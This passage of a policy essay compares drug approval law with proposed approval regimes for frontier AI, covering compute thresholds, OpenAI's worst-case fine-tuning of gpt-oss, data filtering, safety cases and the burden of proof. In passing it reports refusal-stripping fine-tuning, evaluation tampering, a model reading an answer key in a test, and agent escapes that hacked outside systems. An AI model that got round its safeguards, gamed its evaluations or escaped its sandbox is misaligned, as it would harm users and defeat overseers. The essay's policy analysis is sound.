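| WebGPT, which answers questions with a web browser | About 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on some tests | None | Up to 10 times higher |
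| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |

These gains are narrow. A small model with a calculator beats a large one without one at arithmetic, but that is little evidence that it could plan a cyberattack. The ratio can also become absurdly large where extra training compute barely helps, because matching the improvement would take more compute than anyone could afford. For one mathematics test, Davidson and colleagues extrapolated a ratio of 1.2 million, and they described some of their estimates as implausibly high. They ran no experiments and based every estimate on other people's papers.

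More recent measurements mostly report scores or task lengths instead, and the gains vary widely. In 2025, OpenAI tried several extra methods to improve an open-weight model's hacking, and none added more than four percentage points. Newer models gained much more from larger token budgets in AISI's tests and from a better harness in ARC Prize's tests. The size of the gain probably depends on whether something specific, such as a poor memory, was holding the model back. If so, a regulator can't predict the gain from the effort put into the change.

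### The European Commission's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and, for the most capable ones, evaluating and reducing serious risks. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the Act's own threshold, which is 10²⁵ operations for the most capable models and 10²³ for others. Changes that the original developer makes to its own model, before or after release, don't create a new one.

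For Toolformer, the threshold of a third of the original training compute would be 5 × 10²¹ operations. The fine-tuning used about 10¹⁹, or 1/500 of that, although on some tests the result matched a model with 20 times the training compute. Step-by-step prompting uses no training compute, so it would never approach the threshold. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can also take very little compute. A company that added 40% more training to teach a model Icelandic, however, would become a provider even if the model were no more dangerous than before.

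The one-third test is practical because a company can work out its compute in advance, whereas it can measure a gain in capability only after making the change. Williams and colleagues think that a good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure, resist gaming and leave out harmless developers. Compute is easy to measure but tracks risk badly. They say that the EU's AI Office expected very few modifiers to come under the rules. The test is a reasonable way to decide which companies must write documentation, but a regulator who used it to decide when an approval had lapsed would miss most of the changes described here.

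### OpenAI attacks its own model

If a regulator can't review every modification, it can ask the developer to anticipate the worst ones. Fine-tuning can quickly undo trained refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently defeat existing protections against tampering within several hundred training steps or fewer. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, as it did in research cited by Williams and colleagues that used ordinary, harmless data.

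Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has expert knowledge, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused, with little loss of general ability. For biology, OpenAI trained it to use a web browser and to spot errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, it gave the model a command line and 264 practice challenges.

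The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below "High", the level at which its rules require stronger protections. In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average. Before training, the model refused almost every question about the stages of making a biological weapon. Afterwards, it beat the experts' baseline score of about 20%. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

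Training did little to improve the model's hacking. Without hints, the model solved none of the simulated network attacks, and the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. Its failures were mostly general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which more practice at hacking did not fix.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the principle of testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Under this approach, the safety evidence has to cover the worst version that a specified attacker could make, rather than the model as released. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach the High capability threshold even after being trained as an attacker might train it. FDA's guidance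 on abuse-deterrent painkillers similarly has companies crush and dissolve their own tablets.

That conclusion depends on how OpenAI had classified o3. Three weeks before the release, OpenAI had started to treat another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a model about as capable as o3 may not have been far below that threshold. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their data were limited, that their scaffolding was simple, and that they didn't fine-tune the rival open models they used for comparison. Their attacker had only the methods of 2025, but people who hold the weights can use any method developed later. The study therefore supports a claim about what one class of attacker could do in 2025, and a regulator would need to add a wide margin to it because nobody can recall the weights.

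### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make a model that an attacker could not easily make dangerous. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data with text about topics such as dangerous viruses removed. A list of keywords flagged about 8% of the documents. The stronger filter removed every flagged document. In the weaker one, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training.

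The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. They removed questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology, since choosing the longest answer scored 46%, where chance would give 25%. Then they attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models regained little of the knowledge and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier kinds of protection. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not weaken them either, although it quickly disabled the safeguards that had been added to comparison models after training.

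But the filtered models could still answer dangerous questions well when the researchers put a passage with the answer into the prompt. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no defence the researchers tried held when the attacker combined fine-tuning with the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much. This is less reassuring for a model that can collect a hundred passages and combine them.

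Filtering gives a regulator evidence about what went into a model, while refusal training shows how the model usually behaves. An inspector could check the filter and the data, much as the FDA checks how a company makes a drug as well as how patients respond to it. However, the fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed. The models were also small, and larger ones might work out some of the missing knowledge. Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved certain biology data in gpt-oss's training set, and the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

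Filtering can also remove something useful. Manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine, which criminals can't easily turn into methamphetamine, so they could keep their cold medicines on open shelves. In 2023, the FDA's advisers concluded that phenylephrine taken by mouth does not relieve a blocked nose. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability. But they left virology out of their measure of harmless biology because it overlapped too much with the filtered topics, so their results don't show how much a vaccine researcher would lose.

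### How drug and device regulators treat changes

Regulators have long dealt with manufacturers who change a drug after approval. Williams and colleagues describe the European system, in which a company can make minor changes, such as small adjustments to manufacturing, by notifying the authorities, but needs approval before making changes that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. American law adds a middle category, in which the company tells the FDA and may ship the changed drug 30 days later unless the agency objects.

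Some changes to an approved drug create a new product that needs its own application. Purdue had to file one for the crush-resistant OxyContin, although the molecule and the doses were the same. It did not have to repeat all the original trials because it could show that the new tablet delivered the drug to the blood in much the same way. Makers of generic drugs use the same approach. In a typical study, a few dozen volunteers take both versions, and FDA generally requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two versions' drug levels in the blood to lie between 80% and 125%.

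Bioequivalence testing works because the level of a drug in the blood predicts most of what it does. No comparable measurement exists for a language model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time to a set of unrelated questions the researchers had selected, such as what it would wish for. A test of its coding alone would not have revealed this. An equivalence test for AI would have to cover many abilities and behaviours, and a developer could leave out the one that changed.

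FDA has a more flexible arrangement for medical devices, including those that contain AI. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, the maker of software that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, and to release the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours in a fixed set of test images, with no more false alarms than the current one.

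The developer of a hosted model could file a similar plan. It might ask for permission to raise token limits, add certain tools or continue training, and agree to stop if scores on tests of dangerous abilities passed a stated limit. The regulator would review the method once instead of reviewing every update. The plan would suit routine improvements by the developer, but it would not bind a customer who wrote a better scaffold or anyone who had downloaded the weights. FDA can also keep device plans narrow because each device has an intended use. Approving a plan broad enough to cover a year of changes to a general-purpose model might amount to approving a product that nobody had seen.

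### Who has to prove that a modified model is safe

Williams and colleagues consider three ways to deal with the people they call downstream developers, who modify a model that another company built:

- Governments could regulate the modifiers directly, by requiring them to register, test the modified model or add safeguards.
- They could make the original developer responsible for limiting what others can do to the model. It might vet customers, monitor their fine-tuning, or build a margin for likely modifications into its safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use.
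- They could pass no new rules, and instead issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies.

They recommend issuing guidance now, placing duties on original developers, and regulating modifiers directly only if that proves necessary. Under the test they sketch for that case, a modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had other reasons to think its change could create an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register, and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it. This would cover removing a model's refusals with little compute, which the one-third test misses.

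Showing that the modified model still fits the original safety case would be much cheaper than writing a new one. REACH works similarly for customers who stay within a supplier's conditions of use. But this depends on the original developer publishing conditions precise enough to follow, which it may have little reason to do unless the law requires it.

Duties on the original developer work best for hosted models, because the developer can see what its customers do and cut them off. EU law similarly requires sellers of certain chemicals used in explosives to check buyers and report suspicious purchases. A developer that releases open weights loses that control, and Williams and colleagues accept that many of the duties would then be impractical. Direct duties on modifiers would reach companies and the websites that host their models, but criminals would not register. These duties would mostly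 prevent accidental harm and make modified models harder to find. The duty to prove in advance that an open model resists malicious modification therefore has to fall on whoever publishes it.

### Expiry dates and retesting

An approval could also lapse after a set time. Suppose tests show that a model is well below a dangerous level, by a margin equivalent to a factor M of training compute, and that new methods of using it add a factor *g* each year. The margin runs out after

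T = ln M ÷ ln *g*

years. If M is 20 and *g* is 3 (illustrative figures), the approval should expire before about 2.7 years have passed. If *g* is 10, it should expire before 1.3 years. But a single change as large as Toolformer's would use up the whole margin at once, and an expiry date would not help until it arrived. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer" of this kind, while noting that nobody knows how the gains from different methods add up.

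A retesting trigger can respond to sudden jumps in capability. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, which the company rewrote in February 2026, combined a trigger with an expiry date. It called for a new full assessment when a model had gained the equivalent of four times the compute, counting better algorithms as well as extra training, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Triggers depend on somebody noticing and reporting the change, and a developer that would have to pause sales has a reason not to look very hard. An expiry date applies even if nobody notices a change, so it also covers progress by outsiders.

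The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens by default when the date passes. The EU first approves a new pesticide ingredient for at most ten years, and the manufacturer must apply to renew it. If the review runs late through no fault of the manufacturer, the Commission extends the approval, sometimes repeatedly, so the product stays on sale based on old evidence. For a hosted model, approval could end unless the developer had submitted new results, with a short extension only if the regulator was late. This would give the developer a reason to start testing early, but it would do nothing about published weights.

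### Antibiotics lose their effect

Antibiotics are the main exception to the rule that an approved drug's effects stay the same. The molecule doesn't change, but bacteria evolve to resist it. At one London hospital, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococcus strains resistant to penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. An approval based on 1946 trials would have been badly out of date within two years.

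Regulators and doctors deal with this by repeatedly testing the bacteria rather than the drug. US laboratories measure how much of each antibiotic is needed to stop the growth of gonorrhoea samples from clinics around the country. Health officials have generally stopped recommending a drug for gonorrhoea once more than 5% of samples resist it. In 2007, they stopped recommending ciprofloxacin and related drugs for gonorrhoea on this basis, but doctors could still prescribe them for other infections.

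A regulator could monitor an approved AI model much as laboratories monitor bacteria for antibiotic resistance. Every few months, testers would apply the newest public scaffolds and fine-tuning methods to the unchanged model. If it reached a score agreed in advance, the regulator would close one use or one level of access. The approval would then cover the model together with the methods known on a certain date. The comparison is imperfect, partly because resistance mostly makes an antibiotic less useful, while a new scaffold may make a model more dangerous. Testers also will not be able to sample criminals' private software the way laboratories can sample bacteria from ordinary patients.

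Antibiotics also show how slowly an approval can be withdrawn. FDA approved enrofloxacin, a close relative of ciprofloxacin, for poultry in 1996. In October 2000, it proposed to withdraw the approval because people were catching resistant bacteria from chickens. Once FDA had shown that there were serious questions about the drug's safety, the burden fell on Bayer, the manufacturer, to prove that it was still safe. Bayer failed to do so, but it could keep selling the drug for poultry until the ban took effect in September 2005. An AI model would be obsolete before a ruling that took that long, so an AI regulator would need the power to suspend the approval while the developer made its case.

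## Which parts of the drug and chemical model carry over to AI

An AI regulator could adopt the rule that made Bayer prove its case without repeating the five years of argument that followed. Each feature of drug and chemical law rests on its own assumption, so a legislature can keep some features, change others and drop the rest.

| Feature | What it assumes | What damages it for AI | Form that could survive | Used in 2025 or 2026 |
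|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays and proves | The developer can produce the evidence most cheaply | Outsiders may find abilities that the developer missed | The developer pays, and independent testers do part of the work | EU AI Act, for the most capable models |
| No sale without evidence | Few people are exposed before sale | Agents under test have reached outsiders, and the worst harms have never happened | A separate permission for each step that is harder to undo | China, for public chatbots, mainly to control content |
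| Protocols agreed in advance | Test methods stay current for years | Better elicitation appears within months | Fix the threshold and a minimum effort, and allow stronger methods | US benchmarks for hacking ability, which are classified |
| Regulator sees the raw data | The data show what the product did to people | Results depend on the tester, and logs hold private conversations | Test transcripts, and a version of the model without safeguards | EU powers since August 2026 |
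| Inspection of laboratories | A sound process gives a predictable product | Nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its training records | Inspect security, data filters and the isolation of test agents | Outside auditors, under a voluntary US accord |
| Staged trials | An early mistake harms a few volunteers | Every copy has the full capability, and one user may harm many people | Stages of access instead of stages of dose | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which went to selected users first |
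| Safety margins | Harm rises with a single measurable dose | Capability has no single scale and can jump | A margin for each named capability, with an expiry date | EU code of practice |
| Incident reporting | Somebody recognises the harm and reports it | Developers may not know what their agents did | Reports of near misses, and searches of stored logs | EU AI Act and California's SB 53 |
| Recall | Supplies run out | Copied weights do not | A switch-off for hosted models, and more proof before weights are published | EU power to withdraw a model |

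### Fixing the test before anyone runs it

A drug company that could choose its measure of success after the trial would usually find one that made the drug look effective. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on any single measure, its chance of looking effective on at least one of 20 independent measures is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Agreeing on the protocol before the trial prevents this.

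A developer hopes for a low score on a capability test. Extra methods can only raise the best score, so the developer gains by leaving methods out. An agreement for AI would therefore specify the required test methods, a minimum budget and the score that counts as dangerous. Testers could add newer methods. Uplift trials would also need a minimum number of participants, because a developer who hopes to find no effect could run a trial too small to detect one.

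The US government has moved toward fixed thresholds but keeps them secret. Under an order of 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses the threshold. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), De Mooy proposes publishing the thresholds, as export law long did with the key lengths at which encryption needed a licence, and keeping the test methods classified. Developers would then know the rule but could not train on the test questions.

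### What an inspector would look at

FDA reviewers receive the records of individual patients and often rerun the company's analysis. The AI equivalent is the transcript of each test run. METR could not have learned from a score alone that GPT-5.6 Sol had read an answer key. Regulators would also need a version of the model without trained refusals. Sending them the weights would create another place from which the weights could be stolen, so testers should work on the developer's computers or through an interface. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the European Commission adopted rules on 20 July for its own evaluations, including access through such interfaces.

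Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so inspectors visit drug factories to check the manufacturing process instead of testing every tablet. An AI inspector could not predict a model's behaviour by examining the developer's process, but could check how the developer stores the weights, whether it filtered the data it claims to have filtered, and whether agents under test can reach the internet. These questions have fairly clear answers, so inspection is one of the easier features to carry over to AI.

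Staffing is a practical obstacle. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies as of 2022. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. There are far fewer leading AI developers than banks, so AI regulators do not need as many staff, but 160 people could not rerun many companies' evaluations.

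Outside evaluators could do some of the work. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that across industries, third-party evaluations have consistently been of higher quality than those done by companies or their contractors. But an evaluator that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to please the developer. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. The institute suggests charging the industry compulsory fees and having the regulator hire the evaluators. The FDA already collects fees from drug companies, though critics say the fees make it too eager to approve drugs.

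### Counting incidents

American drug companies must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning about a serious and unexpected side effect. Doctors usually don't have to report side effects, and many don't. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of systems that rely on such reports and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported.

AI has no equivalent of the doctor who notices that something is wrong. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists that the European Commission has received reports from AI companies but lacks an overall picture. She said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that her officials had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

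Developers of hosted models can keep logs and search them after someone discovers a new kind of misuse, whereas a drug company can't go back and examine patients it never met. Regulators could require a search of stored logs after each serious incident, within limits that protect users' privacy. They could also collect reports of near misses, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends. American pilots have reported their own errors to a system run by NASA since the 1970s, partly because doing so can spare them a penalty. Developers may need a similar incentive, since a frank report could lead to an investigation.

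### Where to put the gate

The Ada Lovelace Institute holds that an approval gate belongs after the risk can be identified and before it spreads. Drug law has two such gates, one before the first human trial and one before sale. Earlier gates would leave officials with too little evidence to judge, and later ones would come when people were already taking the drug.

For foundation models, the institute recommends a gate before market release, which it calls the most obvious point "at which risks can proliferate". For large training runs, it asks only that developers notify the regulator. This follows from the principle, because nobody can test a model before it exists, though developers can forecast its capabilities from smaller models.

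The same principle gives more than one gate when applied to each step of a model's life:

| Step | What testers can know beforehand | What the step exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A forecast from smaller models | Little, if the weights are secure |
| Connecting agents to live networks | Results of tests in sealed environments | Other people's computer systems |
| Access for selected partners | Results with tools and red-teaming | The partners, and anyone they leak to |
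| Public hosting | Partners' experience, tests of safeguards | Millions of users, until the developer switches the model off |
| Publishing weights | A record of hosted use, worst-case fine-tuning | Everyone, permanently |

A required review before AI agents connect to live networks might have prevented July's attack on Hugging Face, if the inspectors had found the hole in the agents' isolation. It would correspond to the FDA's review before the first human trial. Under that review, a company can begin the trial after 30 days unless officials object. A similar rule would suit AI testing, because developers test constantly and a slow approval process could halt it.

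Existing law may not cover that step. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers this year's agent hacks. The Act exempts research activities, but people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A legislature could settle the matter by naming internal use in the statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in June, does so.

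### Safety cases and affirmative safety

When officials can't list the tests that would show a product is safe, they can ask its maker for a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that the product is safe enough. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator has to identify the major hazards of its platform and explain how it controls them, and the regulator must accept the case before the platform operates.

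In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments an AI developer can make for a model's safety into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Developers relied mainly on inability until models began to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, and they now depend more on controls. The FDA's idea of examining medical chatbots the way doctors are examined resembles an argument from trustworthiness.

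A safety case often combines several arguments. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that its model can't help a novice make a virus, and 90% confident that its filters would stop such help if the model could give it. If the arguments fail independently, the chance that both fail is

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%

The same testers may have assessed both the model's knowledge and its filters. If they lacked the skill to draw out the knowledge, they probably lacked the skill to beat the filters too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the argument that the model lacks the knowledge is wrong, and a 50% chance that the filters fail in those cases. The chance that both safeguards fail is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. A regulator reading a safety case would therefore have to look for weaknesses the arguments share, as well as checking each argument.

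The term "affirmative safety" comes from Akash Wasil and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. The developers' evidence would cover a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. A company can present such evidence voluntarily in a safety case, but affirmative safety would place the burden of proof on the developer, who could not proceed without a convincing case.

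Anthropic followed a milder version of this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The uncertainty led to more safeguards but did not stop the release, much as incomplete toxicity data lead EPA to set a lower limit for a chemical without banning it.

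Safety cases can also give false comfort. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who worked on it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI developer that has already announced a launch date would be under pressure to assume safety too. Regulators can guard against this by employing people whose job is to find flaws in the safety case, as the FDA does with its statisticians.

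### "A burden nobody can meet is a ban"

Anthropic used a version of this argument about jailbreaks when the government suspended Claude Fable 5. Its general form is:

1. A developer may release a model only after proving that it is safe.
2. Proof means ruling out every dangerous ability and every way past the safeguards.
3. Nobody can rule these out for a capable general-purpose model.
4. A rule that nobody can satisfy forbids every release.

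If this is right, legislators who shift the burden of proof are banning capable models without having to defend a ban.

The evidence supports the claim that nobody can rule out every danger, at least for the strongest models. A test gives only a lower bound on capability, and AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has examined. The claim is much less plausible for a small model that can't answer basic questions in biology.

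The definition of proof is easier to criticize. Drug law has never asked companies to rule out every harm, and the OECD lets toxicologists stop testing at a fixed dose. American law did once set an absolute standard for food, in the Delaney Clause of 1958, which barred any additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. When FDA moved to ban saccharin in 1977, partly on this ground, the public protested and Congress blocked the ban. An absolute standard can therefore be politically fragile.

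A regulator can check whether a particular standard amounts to a ban. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 15% chance that a model is dangerous. A test passes every safe model and catches 70% of dangerous ones. After the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is

(0.15 × 0.30) ÷ (0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85) ≈ 5%

In the earlier withdrawal example, the developer of a model with published weights could meet the burden when harm builds up year by year, because the highest acceptable chance that the model was dangerous was 10%. For a single enormous catastrophe, the limit was 0.2%, so no model could pass, however safe it was, unless the test caught about 98.9% of dangerous models. The argument therefore fails for ordinary harms and may succeed for the worst ones, depending on how good the tests are.

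Some people accept the conclusion and don't consider it an objection. They say nobody should release a technology until someone can show that it won't cause a catastrophe. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Anyone who wants a pause can argue for one openly in this way, and legislators can then weigh its downsides.

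When the regulator bears the burden of proof and can't meet it, the product stays on sale. EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which it issued in 1989. A federal court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because EPA had not shown that it chose the least burdensome option. EPA didn't ban another existing chemical under the same law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, until after Congress rewrote it in 2016.

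### Should whoever holds the information carry the burden?

The case for putting the burden on developers usually starts from what they know:

1. Judging a model takes knowledge of how its developer trained it, how it performed in tests and how people use it.
2. The developer has this knowledge, or can get it more cheaply than anyone else.
3. If the law allows sale while evidence is missing, the developer has little reason to look for bad news or to reveal it.
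4. The law should therefore require the developer to produce the evidence, and forbid sale until it does.

A related result in economics is that if buyers assume the worst about a seller who says nothing, sellers with good products have a reason to prove their quality. Sellers with fairly good products then have the same reason, until only the worst stay silent. A rule against selling without evidence makes the regulator assume the worst about any product whose seller provides none.

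But developers don't hold all the relevant information. They learn of some incidents late. For example, OpenAI needed more than a week to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders discover new ways to use models, and intelligence agencies know more than any company about who is trying to build weapons. The argument therefore supports a division of labour in which the government describes the attackers and sets the limits, and the developer produces the evidence about its model.

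The party with the information may also distort it. Drug law addresses this by leaving the burden and the work with the company but requiring agreed protocols, raw data and inspections. The first premise of the case for putting the burden on developers therefore holds only with these safeguards.

A harder objection is that developers' greater knowledge of their models justifies only a duty to disclose, which is much weaker than a ban on sale. Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, which is the duty to bring evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A law could make developers produce all the evidence they have and still require the government to show that a model is too dangerous.

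The record of drug studies after approval suggests that a duty to produce evidence is weak unless companies are barred from selling until they meet it. Five years after FDA's approvals of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 31% of the 85 follow-up studies they owed. They had submitted another 8 for review, according to the study that Carpenter and Ezell quote, and the remaining 51 (60%) had reached neither stage. The same companies had finished their trials before approval because they couldn't sell the drugs without them. These figures cover only one year's drugs, and some of the studies were probably not yet due, so they don't give the failure rate of the whole system. Congress responded in late 2022 by letting FDA require that a company's confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

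An AI developer that promises to monitor a model after release is in a similar position to a drug company after approval. A regulator could keep some leverage by approving a hosted model for only a few months at a time, so that the developer loses the right to sell it if it doesn't provide the promised evidence. A plan like those FDA uses to approve device changes in advance could specify what evidence is required.

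### Delay, capture and speech

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of frontier AI may not exist yet. They think the main obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't think these obstacles are permanent. American drug regulators gained the power to block products before sale over decades, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Carpenter and Ezell expect lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, to help regulators learn what a stricter system would need.

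They also see a weakness in this advice, because a severe enough disaster might happen before regulators have learned much and might leave a situation "from which it is hard to escape". Since their paper came out in 2024, regulators have gained actual incidents to study, but they still have nothing for AI like Hy's law, which is used to estimate the number of severe cases from the number of mild ones.

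The Ada Lovelace Institute supports a stricter approach, but it acknowledges that high compliance costs could favour large companies and suggests lighter requirements for small ones. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Nat Purser of that institute told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

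Writers at the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, two American think tanks that favour limited government, have opposed licensing AI. Adam Thierer of R Street and Neil Chilson attacked the idea of an FDA for algorithms within weeks of the 2023 Senate hearing. The critics' main concerns are delay, regulatory capture and free speech.

Delay hurts an AI developer proportionally more than a drug company. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, which is equal to about 6% of the 13 or so years a new drug may then have without generic competition. If an AI model stays ahead of its rivals for four months, a 30-day review takes up a quarter of that lead. Users also go without a good product while officials examine it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better.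 Other researchers attributed part of the fall to a worldwide decline in drug discovery.

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Established developers can afford lawyers and evaluators, and a licence keeps newcomers out, so critics were suspicious when Sam Altman asked for licensing. A size threshold helps, but it also exempts a small company that builds something dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation needs something close to an oligopoly. If they are right, the concentration that critics fear also helps make the regime workable.

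The speech objection applies mainly in the United States, where courts are very reluctant to let the government require permission before publication. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that requiring an export licence to publish encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion. In 2012 another appeals court overturned, on free speech grounds, the conviction of a drug salesman who had promoted a medicine for off-label uses. Supporters of licensing can reply that weights run a machine and communicate almost nothing to a human reader. How American courts will resolve this is uncertain. The objection is strongest for published weights, but so is the argument for demanding proof beforehand, because nobody can recall weights once they are released. The objection seems weaker for hosted models, because selling access to one looks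 more like an ordinary commercial service.

### What the United States requires

The order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and they help officials choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance.

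The administration had completed the voluntary framework by 3 August, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relies on Axios' unnamed sources, says that open models are exempt. If so, the review leaves out the models that developers cannot withdraw after release.

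Ropes & Gray expects that broad participation could turn voluntary review into a standard that companies feel obliged to meet. De Mooy thinks developers already comply because resisting would be worse for them. In September, the heads of the leading companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors, but it is also voluntary.

Congress has not agreed on a replacement. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities and Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, summarised in Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500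 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models and publish safety plans, and outside evaluators would report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Developers would bear the burden of production, and the government would bear the burden of persuasion. The Commerce Department could no longer suspend a model by letter, as it did with Fable 5.

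| | US drug law | US order of June 2026 | EU AI Act, most capable models | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces evidence | The company | Companies that volunteer, and the NSA | The company, with outside experts | The company, with outside evaluators |
| If evidence is missing | No sale | Sale | Sale, with a possible fine or order later | Sale, with penalties under the bill's reporting duties |
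| Who can stop a product | FDA | Nobody, under this order | The Commission | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster than Congress. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. As passed in 2025, it requires them to describe how they use outside evaluators but not to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

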